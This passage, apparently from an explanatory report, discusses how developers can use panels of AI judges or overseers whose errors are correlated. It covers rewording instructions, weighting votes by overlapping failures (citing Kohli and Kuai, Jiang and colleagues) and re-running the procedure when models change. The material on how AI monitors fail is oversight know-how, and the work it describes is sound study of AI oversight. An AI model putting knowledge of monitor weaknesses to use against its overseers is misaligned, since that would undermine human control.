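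A developer may avoid some of this work by changing how she uses the overseers she has, but only some changes help. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, had more success by giving less weight to overseers whose failures overlapped with one another's or with those of the model under review, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. They counted shared failures on easy questions most heavily, because two capable models rarely both fail an easy question by chance.

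The developer should repeat the procedure whenever she replaces an overseer or the model it checks, because a new version may have learned from different teachers. Hossain and colleagues also warn that estimates of shared error may not carry over to a different panel or task.
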